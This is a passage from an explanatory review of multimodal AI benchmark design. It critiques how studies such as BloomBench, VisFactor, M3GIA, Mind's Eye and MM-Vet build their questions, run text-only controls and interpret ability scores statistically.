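| Wrong | Wrong | Core deficit | A misread question, or two unlucky guesses |

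A single pair is weak evidence, because a model that guesses on questions with two options will produce each of the four possible outcomes about a quarter of the time, or about 11 times in 45 pairs. Accuracy well below chance is more informative, because guessing doesn't explain it. Some models were below chance on the altered pictures but did well on the originals, while others did the reverse. Most were above chance on both but worse than people.

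GPT-4o was in the first group, and its explanations suggest why. When shown the bridge that really narrows, it described the narrowing as an illusion, which would be sensible for an ordinary photograph of a bridge but is wrong for this one.

Li and colleagues also report that people were about equally accurate on both sets, while almost no model was. But with 45 questions in each set, a model with a true accuracy of 60% on both would typically show a gap of up to 10 points by chance. Their summary that larger models show more deficits and shortcuts is also hard to reconcile with their observation that a model's susceptibility to the altered pictures had no simple relationship with its size.

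They acknowledge that the method takes too much work for a large benchmark. Animation reduces that work. In some of the clips by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, an object moves towards a barrier with a hole in it, and changing the size of the hole changes whether the object should stop or pass through.

### Letting a language model write the questions

*Almieyar-Oryx-BloomBench* (Abootorabi, Ghahroodi and colleagues, June 2026) is much larger because a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did most of the writing. It divides Bloom's six levels into 106 types of task and has 7,747 questions in English and Arabic. Given a task type and its level, Gemini wrote ten scenarios, each with search terms. After a web search for images, it wrote a question and answer about each image. Another step turned these into multiple-choice questions, with one wrong option designed as a trap.

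Abootorabi and colleagues checked the quality of a sample of 969 questions that covered every task type. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 15 as faulty, and human reviewers confirmed all 15 and found no others, which gives a quality rate of 98.45%. The reviewers were supposed to check whether each question fitted its level, but only one person reviewed each question, so the study could not measure whether reviewers agreed with each other. This is a serious gap because the taxonomy's levels are hard to apply.

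Judging by their content alone, some questions may not belong at their assigned level. "Remember" includes 95 questions about colour, along with others about shape, size and texture. Answering them requires knowing words such as "red", but they otherwise test perception, which is how MME classifies colour. Recognising flags and traffic signs, also under "Remember", fits the heading better.

"Create" has the opposite problem, because models don't create anything. They might, for example, choose the best ending for a poem from four options. Abootorabi and colleagues call this "discriminative creativity" and consider it a prerequisite for writing well. But judging which ending is best clearly belongs under "Evaluate", the level below, and people who judge poems well can't always write good ones.

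The table shows accuracy on the English questions when models answered with a letter.

| Level | Questions | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 2,948 | 88% | 85% | 79% |
| Understand | 1,592 | 93% | 94% | 90% |
| Apply | 499 | 88% | 82% | 78% |
| Analyse | 1,431 | 91% | 87% | 84% |
| Evaluate | 592 | 93% | 89% | 86% |
| Create | 685 | 86% | 79% | 77% |

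Scores do not fall as the level rises. Seven of the eight models did better on "Evaluate", the fifth level, than on "Remember", the first. But each task type has its own images and nobody matched the questions for difficulty, so this isn't evidence against Bloom's order. A better test would use one question at each level about the same picture, and check whether models that answer the "Evaluate" question correctly also answer the "Understand" question correctly.

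Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that models struggle substantially with factual recall. The scores in the table hardly support this claim, which relies on a second scoring method. That method ignores the letter a model chooses and calculates the probability the model assigns to each option's wording, averaged over its length. On "Remember", Gemma 3 27B chose the right letter 86% of the time but scored only 14% by this method, while guessing would score 25%. A score so far below chance suggests that the method favoured wrong options for some reason other than a lack of knowledge, perhaps their wording or length.

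BloomBench's categories can also reveal gaps in other benchmarks. Abootorabi and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash assign 1,080 questions from MMMU, the collection of college exam questions, to the 106 task types. It put 717 of them, or 66.4%, under "Analyse", 134 under "Understand", 77 under "Remember", 47 under "Apply", 6 under "Create" and 5 under "Evaluate". The other 94 didn't fit anywhere. Forty-five of the task types, including detecting toxic content and writing dialogue, had no matching questions.

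It is believable that a set of exam questions would have almost none in "Evaluate" and "Create", but the share for "Analyse" is much less certain. Nearly half of the "Analyse" questions, 344 in all, are labelled "math reasoning", while "applying a mathematical formula" is a task type under "Apply". If all 344 belonged under "Apply", "Analyse" would fall to 35% and "Apply" would rise to 36%. A designer who wants to use such a mapping should have people classify a sample of the questions independently and check how often they agree with the model.

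### Does the question need its image?

One of BloomBench's sample questions asks which element of a picture clashes with the classical style of a sculpture. The options are the figure's curly hair, its dramatic expression, its flowing drapery and a modern smartphone. Nobody needs the picture to choose the smartphone. The instructions to Gemini required questions that depend only on the image, but a designer still has to check whether the questions meet that requirement.

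The usual check is a text-only control. The designer removes the image, keeps the question and options, and compares a model's accuracy with its accuracy on the full question and with chance. If questions are either answerable from the text or pure guesses, the share that is answerable is roughly

(text-only accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The paper that introduced MMStar made this control well known in 2024. Without images, Google's Gemini Pro scored 42.9% on MMMU and beat random choice by more than 24 points on average across six benchmarks. An open model, Sphinx-X-MoE, scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, far more than the language model it was built from, which suggests that some of the questions were in its multimodal training data. MMStar therefore excludes questions that language models could often answer from the text, and people reviewed the rest.

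More recent benchmarks vary in how much their questions depend on images. Open models lost 34 to 61 points without the images in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), so its questions depend on them strongly. On *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark covering many academic subjects, removing the images lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score from 45.2% to 20.4% and GPT-5 Mini's from 21.3% to 9.8%. Its designers read 60 of the questions that GPT-5 Mini still got right and found that many had enough clues in the text to be answered without the image.

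Very low text-only scores need checking too. *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025) tested models on images from materials science. Without the images, GPT-4o's score dropped by 25 points to 34%, about 10 points above guessing. Llama 4 Maverick scored only 6%, mainly because it stopped following the instructions when there was no image, so its score doesn't measure how much the questions depend on images.

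To avoid such odd behaviour, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, swapped images instead of removing them. For example, a model might get a question about the Earth's layers with a diagram of a brain. They also tried keeping the image and options but swapping the question. The table shows the accuracy of three open models voting together on four of the study's 23 benchmarks.

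| Benchmark | Nothing swapped | Wrong image | Wrong question | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (is a given object in the picture?) | 90% | 56% | 50% | 50% |
| MMMU | 45% | 38% | 31% | 27% |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 77% | 61% | 30% | 26% |
| MMBench, Chinese version | 80% | 34% | 70% | 28% |

The formula above, with the last column as chance, implies that the text is enough to answer about 47% of the questions in AI2D and 15% in MMMU. The correct image added only 7 points on MMMU. These models date from 2024, but newer ones, including Qwen3-VL from late 2025, showed the same pattern. Larger models were often better at answering from the text, so designers should run the control on the strongest models they can. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* lacked the resources to do this.

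In MMBench, by contrast, models can often answer from the picture and the options without the question. They scored 70% when given the wrong question. In one example from the study, the picture shows two animals together and the options are competitive, parasitic, symbiotic and predatory, so a model can guess the question. Madaan and colleagues found the same weakness in MMStar, whose designers had worked hard to remove questions that could be answered from the text alone. Only four of the 23 benchmarks needed both the image and the question. For a perception category, being able to answer without the question matters less than being able to answer without the picture, since the model still has to look at the picture.

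The control is also worth running separately for each category. One of those four benchmarks uses photographs from the COCO dataset, and most of its questions looked safe. But on its questions about relative location, models scored 54% with the wrong image, compared with 32% when both inputs were wrong. A "spatial" score from those questions would partly measure knowledge of where things usually are.

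Averages like these don't identify which questions to remove. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested individual questions on people, taking 1,000 each from MMMU, SEED-Bench and ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Five people answered each question without the image, and five answered it with the image but without the question. The researchers counted the question or the image as sufficient on its own if at least three of the five people given it answered correctly. One SEED-Bench question asks what has a green blanket on its back, with the options bicycle, car, horse and building. People could choose the horse without seeing the image, and they could also choose it without the question because horses dominate the image.

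Sorting questions by how models' accuracy changed under the same conditions matched the human labels only 42% of the time, compared with an expected 25% for random labels. A more elaborate statistical method reached 61%. The human labels also contain errors, because if five people guess, at least three will be correct about 10% of the time on a four-option question and half the time on a two-option question. A designer who copies this method should require more correct answers when a question has fewer options.

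## Adapting human cognitive tests for multimodal models

Designers who adapt a test that psychologists have already studied in people start with some evidence of what it measures, whereas those who write new questions have to gather that evidence themselves. For example, if many people have taken a paper-folding test along with other tests, their scores are evidence about which abilities it depends on. Such tests also tend to use simple drawings that require little knowledge, and model scores can be compared with human scores. But a designer usually has to change a test before a model can take it, and the human evidence may not apply to the changed version.

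*Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduces VisFactor, a benchmark adapted from 20 of the 72 tests in the 1976 kit mentioned earlier in connection with CHC theory. The paper's 2026 revision reports scores for 39 models.

### From paper to prompt

Four of the 72 tests require drawing and three require listening. Models can do another 45 from text alone, and GPT-5.5 already scored 82.9% on those. The remaining 20 need pictures and cover ten factors. Closure flexibility, closure speed, visual memory and visualization have three tests each, and spatial relations and spatial scanning have two each. Induction, associative memory, perceptual speed and logical reasoning have one each.

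Huang and colleagues first had two language models shorten each test's instructions, and a person checked the results against the manual. They wanted to prevent trouble with the instructions from lowering the scores, which Messick would call construct-irrelevant difficulty. In the form board test, for example, people decide which of five pieces fit together to make a figure. The original instructions explain how to mark boxes with a plus or minus, and suggest sketching the pieces as a strategy. The shortened version leaves out that suggestion.

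The answer format changed more. Many of the original questions have five options, so someone who guesses gets 20% right. VisFactor asks a separate yes-or-no question about each option and gives credit only if all five answers are right. The probability of doing that with coin flips is

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or 3.1%

The card rotation test requires eight correct judgements about the same shape, which lowers the chance score to 0.4%. When a question asks whether two pictures match, the model must also judge the opposite statement, and then both statements again with the pictures swapped. Across the 20 subtests, these changes cut the average chance score from 22.5% to 2.9%.

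A model that guesses can do better than 3.1%, though. If one option in five is right and the model independently says "yes" to each option with a probability of 0.2, it gets all five answers right with a probability of 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 8.2%.

Strict scoring also makes small error rates look large. A model that answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly will get all five right only 59% of the time, if its errors are independent. On the identical pictures test, most models scored between 30% and 60%, and students scored 91.7%. If errors are independent, those models got 79% to 90% of the single comparisons right, and the students got about 98%. Huang and colleagues find such middling scores strange, because a person would either do the task almost perfectly or have to guess, and they conclude that the models lack genuine reasoning. But a model that compares pictures fairly well and sometimes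 misses a detail would get the same scores.

The format can even hide an ability altogether. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3.1% and 0% on two visual memory subtests, where it gave the same answer to a statement and its negation almost 90% of the time. Ordinary scoring would have given it about half marks for this, so it was right to use the strict rule, which gives no credit. But a score of zero here reflects inconsistent answers and is little evidence of how good the model's visual memory is.

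### New items and the gap with students

Developers could train a model on the kit's fixed set of items, deliberately or not. To guard against this, Huang and colleagues wrote programs that generate new items for 12 of the subtests. The paper-folding program chooses fold lines at random, punches a hole and unfolds the sheet in reverse order, which gives the correct answer. More folds make an item harder. *SpatialViz-Bench*, another generated benchmark, has 1,180 questions on rotation, folding and similar skills. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, generating the questions limits contamination from training data.

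The table compares 31 university students with GPT-5.5 on ten of the subtests. All scores are percentages, and the students took only a sample of the original items.

| Subtest | Students, original items | GPT-5.5, original items | GPT-5.5, new items (easy / normal / hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagramming relationships | 51.7 | 96.7 | No generator |
| Hidden patterns | 56.7 | 70.0 | 100 / 98.8 / 98.8 |
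| Picture-number memory | 100 | 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Map planning | 96.7 | 87.5 | 100 / 95 / 92.5 |
| Card rotations | 83.3 | 50.0 | 60 / 40 / 25 |
| Cube comparisons | 98.3 | 57.1 | 40.5 / 35.7 / 35.7 |
| Incomplete drawings | 55.0 | 5.0 | 30 / 15 / 5 |
| Concealed words | 76.7 | 6.0 | 60 / 44 / 22 |
| Objects hidden by "snow" | 75.0 | 12.5 | 20.8 / 4.2 / 4.2 |
| Choosing a path | 55.0 | 0 | No generator |

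Across all 20 subtests, the students averaged 78.8%, GPT-5.5 55.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 54.0%. Model scores were rising quickly. GPT-5.1 had scored only 30.2% in November 2025, about five months before GPT-5.5 came out. Models released since then may well have narrowed the gap with the students.

The last four subtests in the table account for about half of GPT-5.5's deficit. Three of them are the closure speed tests, in which the model has to name something partly hidden. Huang and colleagues write that people did better on nearly all subtests except diagramming relationships, which depends mostly on knowing what words mean. Their results have other exceptions, since GPT-5.5 scored higher than the students on hidden patterns, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80% on paper folding to the students' 63.3%. A developer would learn more from these subtest scores than from the overall gap of 23 points.

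On the 12 subtests with new items, GPT-5.5 averaged 73.6% on the easy set, 60.4% on the normal set and 50.4% on the hard set. The older GPT-4.1 averaged 28.9%, 23.2% and 22.0%. On some subtests it did better on the hard items than on the normal ones, probably because it was too weak for the difficulty settings to affect its scores much.

The "normal" items use the same settings as the originals, but they aren't equally difficult. GPT-5.5's score rose from 6% to 44% on concealed words and fell from 57.1% to 35.7% on cube comparisons. It didn't do worse on most of the new items, as it should have if it had memorised the old ones, but the difference in difficulty makes this only weak evidence against memorisation. The programs guarantee a correct answer key, but not that a new item measures the same ability as an old one. A designer could check this by giving both sets to the same people and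 seeing whether those who do well on one also do well on the other.

### Does the test measure the same thing in a model?

In the picture-number test, people learn 21 pairs, such as a chair and the number 42, and then give the number for one of the pictures. The kit defines the ability as recalling part of a pair learned earlier. A model receives the pairs and the question together, so it can look up the answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their memory subtests measure whether a model attends to the right content, but they keep the original names to stay faithful to the taxonomy. The students who took the same digital version also scored 100%, probably because they could look at the pairs too, as a perfect score would be surprising if they had to remember all 21.

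Huang and colleagues then investigated how models do the task by replacing the pictures of familiar objects with patterns of lines on a three-by-three grid and varying the number of pairs. In each table cell, the first percentage is for familiar objects and the second is for line patterns.

| Pairs | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen-VL-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.5 / 78.6 | 97.6 / 73.8 | 97.6 / 83.3 |
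| 20 | 83.3 / 57.1 | 73.8 / 45.2 | 88.1 / 47.6 |
| 40 | 88.1 / 52.4 | 85.7 / 38.1 | 90.5 / 2.4 |
| 80 | 92.9 / 33.3 | 85.7 / 9.5 | 73.8 / 7.1 |

With 80 pairs, GPT-4.1 found the right number 92.9% of the time for familiar objects but 33.3% for line patterns. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models turn each picture into a concept, such as "chair", and match the concept with a number. They also tested odd but nameable pictures, such as a horse on the moon, to check whether unfamiliarity explained the low accuracy on line patterns, and accuracy stayed high.

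Naming is a plausible explanation, but line patterns also look much more alike than a chair and a fish do. Another result suggests that this similarity matters. With 20 pairs and a different set of abstract shapes, GPT-4.1 scored 81.0%, almost as high as with familiar objects. Psychologists separate the two explanations by using many pictures of the same kind of thing, such as different leaves, so that naming them doesn't help. If models did well with 80 different leaves, they could not be relying on simple names. If they did badly, we still wouldn't know whether the cause was similarity or the lack of separate names.

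Speed causes a similar problem. The kit defines perceptual speed and spatial scanning as speed at visual tasks, and names another factor "closure speed", but VisFactor scores only whether answers are right. An easy test that separates quick people from slow ones may measure something else when it is untimed. *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Model (2026)* leaves out working memory and processing speed because, in models, they depend largely on technical settings such as how much text a model can take in at once. *KidVis* draws on a list of human visual factors that includes "closure speed", but calls its own category "closure", which is a more accurate name for an untimed test.

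People and models can also fail the same question for different reasons. In the copying test, the test-taker reproduces a line shape on a grid of dots and says where it ends. GPT-4o got every item right when it received the lines as coordinates, but only 6.2% when it received pictures. It could evidently follow the path but couldn't read the directions of the lines. In a separate check, models judged the angles of 20 lines that were not at 45 degrees and got none right, because they always chose the nearest 45-degree direction. Some students said they jumped straight from the start to the end by eye without tracing the path. A low score therefore need not mean that a model is bad at closure flexibility, which the kit defines as holding a shape in mind and separating it from its surroundings.

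The most detailed comparison of people and models on borrowed tests uses text only. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight language models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the models' errors with published human data. In one task, a person hears or reads a list of 16 words several times and recalls as many as possible each time. People recalled about 7 words on the first round and then improved by about 1.5 words per round. Models recalled 13.5 words on the first round and didn't improve, because the list stayed in their input. Hou and colleagues say that the models' results therefore don't measure learning or retention.

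Another task is to say whether each letter in a series matches the one two places earlier. Like people, the models were more likely to wrongly say "match" when the letter had appeared recently in a different position. But the models also said "match" to 33% of ordinary letters that didn't match, compared with 7% for people. Checking only for the human pattern would have missed this much larger error.

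Hou and colleagues also tested whether psychologists' groupings, such as working memory and cognitive control, apply to models. Tasks in the same group correlated no more strongly than tasks in different groups. The groups slightly improved predictions of scores for new model families, but about 15% of random groupings did at least as well. A weak test does not fully explain this result, because in simulations with groups as distinct as those in one human sample, the real grouping nearly always beat at least 95% of random ones. The result may not apply to tests with pictures, or to the strongest models, since only nine of the 54 models had 27 billion parameters or more.

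Hou and colleagues did not give their text versions to people, so differences between people's and models' scores could be due to the changes in the tests. Designers of multimodal tests can avoid this problem by giving the same people both the original and the adapted test before testing any model. If the two sets of scores hardly correlated, evidence that the original test is valid would no longer support the adapted one.

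### Why a high alpha does not confirm ten abilities

Huang and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 across VisFactor's 20 subtests. This shows that the subtests are consistent, but not that they measure a single ability. With 20 subtests, an average correlation of about 0.45 is enough for an alpha of 0.94. A single ability behind all 20 could produce that average, but so could two uncorrelated abilities with ten subtests each, if subtests of the same ability correlated at 0.94.

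A high alpha rules out the possibility that VisFactor's subtests measure ten unrelated abilities. If the ten factors were uncorrelated, alpha could not exceed about 0.61, even if the subtests within each factor agreed perfectly. The factors could still be distinct but related, as CHC theory predicts for people. Testing this requires comparing the correlations within factors with those between factors.

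The paper's appendix reports an average correlation of 0.70 between subtests of the same factor and 0.49 between subtests of different factors. The visualization subtests correlated most strongly with each other, at 0.77. These figures make the factors look somewhat more distinct than they are. Almost every model had a perfect score on the picture-number test, so it could hardly correlate with anything. It is the only subtest for its factor, so it lowers only the average between factors. If its correlations were all zero, leaving it out would raise that average to about 0.55.

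Huang and colleagues also subtracted each model's average score from its 20 subtest scores to remove the general factor. The average correlation was then 0.23 between subtests of the same factor and -0.06 between subtests of different factors. The negative figure is mostly a result of the subtraction, which makes each model's scores add up to zero and would give 20 otherwise unrelated subtests an average correlation of about -1/19, or -0.05. But the positive figure is evidence that subtests of the same factor share something beyond a model's overall level.

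Subtests of the same factor may sometimes share something other than the intended ability. For example, the model has to write a word in all three closure speed subtests, but answers yes or no in most of the others. The averages also don't show which factors are distinct from one another. An auditor could compute HTMT for each pair of the six factors with more than one subtest, but would need more subtests to check the other four.

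VisFactor's correlations with other benchmarks are harder to interpret. Its total score correlated at 0.93 with VisualPuzzles, a set of visual logic puzzles, and at 0.22 with GamiBench, a benchmark on folding origami. Huang and colleagues take the high correlation as a sign that VisFactor measures visual intelligence, and the low one as a sign that it adds something new. But VisFactor includes a paper-folding test, so one would expect its scores to correlate more strongly with GamiBench's. No correlation could count against VisFactor if high ones are read as support and low ones as uniqueness. Some of the correlations are also based on only a few models.

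### M3GIA: five abilities from CHC theory

Song, Li and colleagues (2024) designed *M3GIA* to test five of CHC theory's broad abilities and modelled its questions partly on commercial intelligence tests. They left out memory and speed because they thought these depended too much on technology outside the model, such as databases, and hearing because few models could process sound at the time. The benchmark has 1,800 multiple-choice questions of 18 types, with 300 questions in each of six languages. Questions that depend on culture come from sources in each language and are not translated from English.

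Eighty people per language, 480 in all, answered the questions in their native language. The table compares their average score with the scores of the two best of 24 models, all of which are now old.

| Ability | People | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.6% |
| Acquired knowledge | 79.1% | 75.8% | 72.3% |
| Quantitative knowledge | 65.4% | 60.8% | 42.8% |
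| Fluid reasoning | 69.7% | 54.3% | 50.1% |
| Visual processing | 81.1% | 53.8% | 46.3% |
| All questions | 76.9% | 62.4% | 59.8% |

The models nearly matched people in reading and knowledge but were far behind in visual processing. Without the pictures, GPT-4V's accuracy on the visual-spatial questions fell from 48% to 24%, about what guessing would give, so answering them depends on seeing the pictures.

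Song and colleagues also found that the same few models tended to lead in every ability. They call this "winner takes all" and see it as compelling evidence of general intelligence in models. A general factor would produce this pattern, but so would questions that count towards more than one ability. In each language, 35 of the 60 questions on quantitative knowledge also count towards fluid reasoning, so a model that improves at algebra will score higher on both.

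Their argument that models have a human-like cognitive structure has a similar weakness. For each language, they fitted a factor model to the scores of 60 people and used it to calculate a general intelligence score. The appendix describes this for only four languages, although the paper reports scores for all six. Across AI models, this general intelligence score correlated with overall accuracy at above 0.93. They take this as a sign that the human structure fits the models.

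But the general score is a weighted sum of the same 18 task scores, and almost any positive weights would give a high correlation. If the tasks correlate with one another at 0.5, a total that arbitrarily counts nine of them three times as much as the other nine still correlates with the plain average at 0.99. To test the structure, Song and colleagues would have to check whether the models' scores on the 18 tasks group together as people's do. With 24 models and 18 tasks, they could do this only roughly.

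### Mind's Eye: abstraction, relation and transformation

A designer can also borrow the tasks but write new categories for them. The full title of Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Mind's Eye*, mentions "abstraction, transformation and composition", but the benchmark's three categories are abstraction, relation and transformation. Composition is one of the three transformation tasks and has no category of its own. Sinha and colleagues define the categories as follows:

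- Abstraction is finding a rule or pattern shared by pictures that look different.
- Relation is working out how the parts of one figure correspond to the parts of another.
- Transformation is rotating, folding or combining shapes in the mind to predict the result.

All three definitions name mental operations, but the definitions of abstraction and relation overlap. One example of abstraction is recognising that two figures have the same hierarchical structure even though they are rotated differently. To do that, a model has to match the parts of one figure to those of the other, which is the definition of relation.

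The categories in Mind's Eye are also only loosely tied to theory. The paper presents all three as parts of fluid intelligence and cites Carroll, one of the psychologists behind CHC theory. But M3GIA puts rotating blocks under visual processing, which CHC theory treats as a broad ability separate from fluid intelligence. The 1976 kit also separates rotating a whole object (spatial relations) from folding or rearranging its parts (visualization), while Mind's Eye combines the two under transformation. If a model could rotate shapes but not fold them, its transformation score would hide the difference, although the eight separate task scores would show it.

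The wrong options are the benchmark's most useful feature because they let developers see which mistakes a model tends to make. In a rotation question, one wrong option might be a mirror image and another the right shape turned by the wrong angle. A program draws all 800 questions and varies colour and layout separately from difficulty, so a model can't use them as shortcuts.

Thirty people averaged about 81% across the eight tasks. Gemini 2.5, the best of the 18 models, averaged 33%, while guessing would give about 23%. After the correction for chance described earlier, people score 75% and Gemini 13%. The gap is large, but the models tested are older than the best ones on VisFactor.

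Sinha and colleagues warn readers not to assume that a model which passes a "mental rotation" task is mentally rotating anything. They are less cautious about failure, concluding that models lack the basic mental operations altogether because their scores stayed flat as the questions got harder, while people's scores fell. But scores close to chance have little room to fall, so they would be roughly flat whatever caused the errors. GPT-4.1's scores on VisFactor's generated items were also nearly flat from normal to hard, and a clear decline appeared only with the much stronger GPT-5.5. A decline could also appear on Mind's Eye once a model does well on its easy questions.

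## Rating each question on several abilities

Most of the benchmarks described so far put each task under one heading, although few questions about pictures need only one ability. According to *HumanSightBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday visual perception, scores on MMMU and on MathVista (maths problems with pictures) mix perception, language, prior knowledge and reasoning. M3GIA already counts certain questions towards two abilities, and MERA Multi assigns each dataset to as many skills as it requires. A designer can go further and rate every question on every ability in the taxonomy, so that a chart problem can count as both perception and reasoning.

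### A table of questions and abilities

Educational testers record such ratings in a Q-matrix, a table with a row for each question and a column for each ability. *Curriculum Brain* (2026) traces the idea to work by Tatsuoka in 1983. In the simplest version, 1 means that a question needs the ability and 0 means that it doesn't. Here is a small Q-matrix for questions about a bar chart of fruit sales:

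| Question | Reading values | Arithmetic | Knowledge of fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many apples did the shop sell in May? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| How many more apples than pears did it sell in May? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Which citrus fruit sold best in May? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A shop sold 240 apples and 130 pears. How many is that in total? | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Other versions use levels instead of ones and zeros, so adding two numbers can get a lower arithmetic rating than working out a percentage change.

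A program uses this table and the models' answers to estimate how strong each model is in each ability. This resembles factor analysis, except that someone decides in advance which abilities each question depends on. The program also needs a rule for how abilities combine.

### Two rules for combining abilities

Under a compensatory rule, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. The program adds the abilities, weighted by how much the question relies on each, and subtracts the question's difficulty:

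total = (weight 1 × ability 1) + (weight 2 × ability 2) − difficulty

It then converts the total to a probability of success. A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of 2 gives 88%. If both weights are 1 and the difficulty is 2, a model with abilities of 3 and 1 has the same 88% chance as a model with 2 and 2.

The other rule is that a model needs every ability a question involves to answer it correctly. Suppose a model reads the values on a chart correctly 90% of the time and does the arithmetic correctly 60% of the time. If the two are independent, it answers the second question in the table correctly 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6). In 100 attempts, it would typically fail 36 times on arithmetic alone, 6 times on reading alone and 4 times on both. But a model with the two strengths reversed would also score 54%, so a developer can't tell from the score alone what to fix.

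The other rows of the table can be used to estimate the model's success rate at arithmetic. If the model scores 90% on questions that need only reading, that rate is 0.54 / 0.9 = 0.6. This calculation assumes that the sums are equally hard in both kinds of question and that the model never reaches the right answer by luck.

A common version of the all-needed rule allows for slips and guesses. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and Gu, 2026) uses it to analyse the answers of 2,765 language models to 903 hard maths problems. Each model either has an ability or lacks it. A model with all the abilities a question needs can still slip, so its probability of answering correctly is below 1. Any other model can only answer correctly by guessing, which has a lower probability.

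Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEval*, give an example of each pattern from real text questions. They estimated the skills of 3,811 language models and then compared the accuracy of models with different skills:

| Question and its two skills | Both skills | First only | Second only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People trading books: following events in order, tracking who has what | 74% | 33% | 22% | 10% |
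| A writing task: keeping to a word count, adapting dialogue in Urdu | 93% | 97% | 42% | 12% |

The first question seems to need both skills. Arda and colleagues interpret the second as one where either skill is enough. But models with only the word-count skill did slightly better than those with both, so the question may not need the Urdu skill. Models with the Urdu skill could have scored 42% just because they were better in general.

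For many questions about pictures, the all-needed rule seems more natural, since correct arithmetic on misread values usually gives a wrong answer. But a model with enough background knowledge might guess the value of a blurred bar in a chart, so a designer should check the rule against scores for each type of question.

### MM-Vet: six capabilities in combination

MM-Vet applied multi-ability ratings to multimodal models in 2023. Yu and colleagues labelled each of its 218 questions with the capabilities it needs, from a list of six: recognition, knowledge, reading text, spatial awareness, language generation and maths. For example, working out what a girl will write on a blackboard requires finding the right child, reading the problem and solving it. The questions cover 16 combinations of these capabilities, and GPT-4 scores each free-text answer from 0 to 1.

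However, MM-Vet scores a model on each capability by averaging its marks on all the questions that need that capability, whatever else they need, and uses no combination rule. GPT-4V scored 89.2% on questions that need only recognition, but its recognition score was 67.5%, because most recognition questions also need other capabilities. A developer who saw only the 67.5% would underestimate how well the model recognises things.

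These scores can be misleading. GPT-4V Turbo, a newer version of the model, scored 46.2% on maths when it received the pictures at low resolution and 69.5% when it received them at high resolution. The sharper pictures probably helped it read the numbers rather than improving its arithmetic, because every maths question in MM-Vet also requires reading text.

The separate scores for each combination are more informative, but they are based on few questions. GPT-4V scored 77.5% on reading text alone and 44.5% on reading plus maths, as expected if needing maths makes questions harder. Yet it scored 73.9% on reading, maths and spatial awareness together. Under the all-needed rule, adding a requirement can't make otherwise equally difficult questions easier. The published scores imply that only 11 questions need reading and maths alone, and only 14 need all three abilities, so the 29-point difference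 could easily be chance.

*MM-Vet v2* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) expanded the benchmark to 517 questions and added a seventh capability, understanding sequences of images and text. It scores capabilities in the same way as the original.

### Rating how much a question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) rates questions on graded scales. Unlike a one or a zero, a graded scale can distinguish a question that needs a little knowledge from one that needs a lot. The method is called ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels). Each scale has a rubric that describes its levels, and GPT-4o rates the questions. The researchers compared its ratings with people's and also tried two other language models as raters.

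The scales cover mental abilities, such as verbal comprehension, attention and metacognition, and kinds of knowledge. They also cover three features that make a question harder without being part of the ability under test: its length, how unusual it is and how hard its answer is to guess. Most benchmarks leave these features out of their taxonomies, although Messick would count them as likely sources of construct-irrelevant variance. Rating them lets an auditor check whether a "reasoning" score fell because the questions needed more reasoning or because they got longer.

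Because the ratings have levels, the method can describe a model's ability on the same scale as the questions. If a model answers most questions at level 2 correctly and fails most at level 4, its ability is around 3. Unlike a percentage score, this estimate doesn't depend on how many easy questions the benchmark contains. It also doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested, as the results of HTMT and factor analysis do.

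Zhou and colleagues then train a program, called an assessor, to predict from a question's ratings whether a particular model will answer it correctly. The assessor can make predictions for questions the model has never attempted, so a company with a new task could rate the task's demands and predict how well a model would do before paying for a full test.

But accurate predictions don't by themselves show that the listed abilities are the right ones. Arda and colleagues predicted which questions 200 new models would get right, and scored those predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their program scored 0.68 when it had no answers from the new models and gave them all the same average profile, and 0.69 when it had 7,618 answers from each. Almost all of its accuracy therefore came from estimating how hard each question was, and very little from estimating what each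 model was good at.

A list of abilities should therefore have to outperform a single difficulty rating. Zhou and colleagues compared their scales with such a rating, with Bloom's levels, and with a list of six kinds of generative task. Anyone who adapts the method to images should repeat the comparison with difficulty, since the new scales might just be an elaborate way of rating difficulty.

### Do the estimated abilities hold up on other questions?

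In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's estimated abilities stay the same when the questions change. They listed 35 mathematical abilities, some of them kinds of knowledge, such as algebra, and others mental processes, such as multi-step problem solving. A language model rated the questions on these abilities. Experts reviewed the whole list and checked 10% of the ratings. The researchers then estimated the abilities of 41 models separately on each of three maths benchmarks.

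For each ability, they checked whether each pair of benchmarks ranked the models in a similar order. The median correlation was 0.66. Of the 19 abilities with enough questions in every benchmark, 14 had correlations above 0.5 for all three pairs.

This is decent evidence of convergent validity, but it doesn't show that the abilities are distinct, because a model that is good at maths in general will rank high in both algebra and geometry on every benchmark. Campbell and Fiske's test for distinctness is whether algebra scores on one benchmark correlate more with algebra scores than with geometry scores on another. The researchers could compute this from the estimates they already have.

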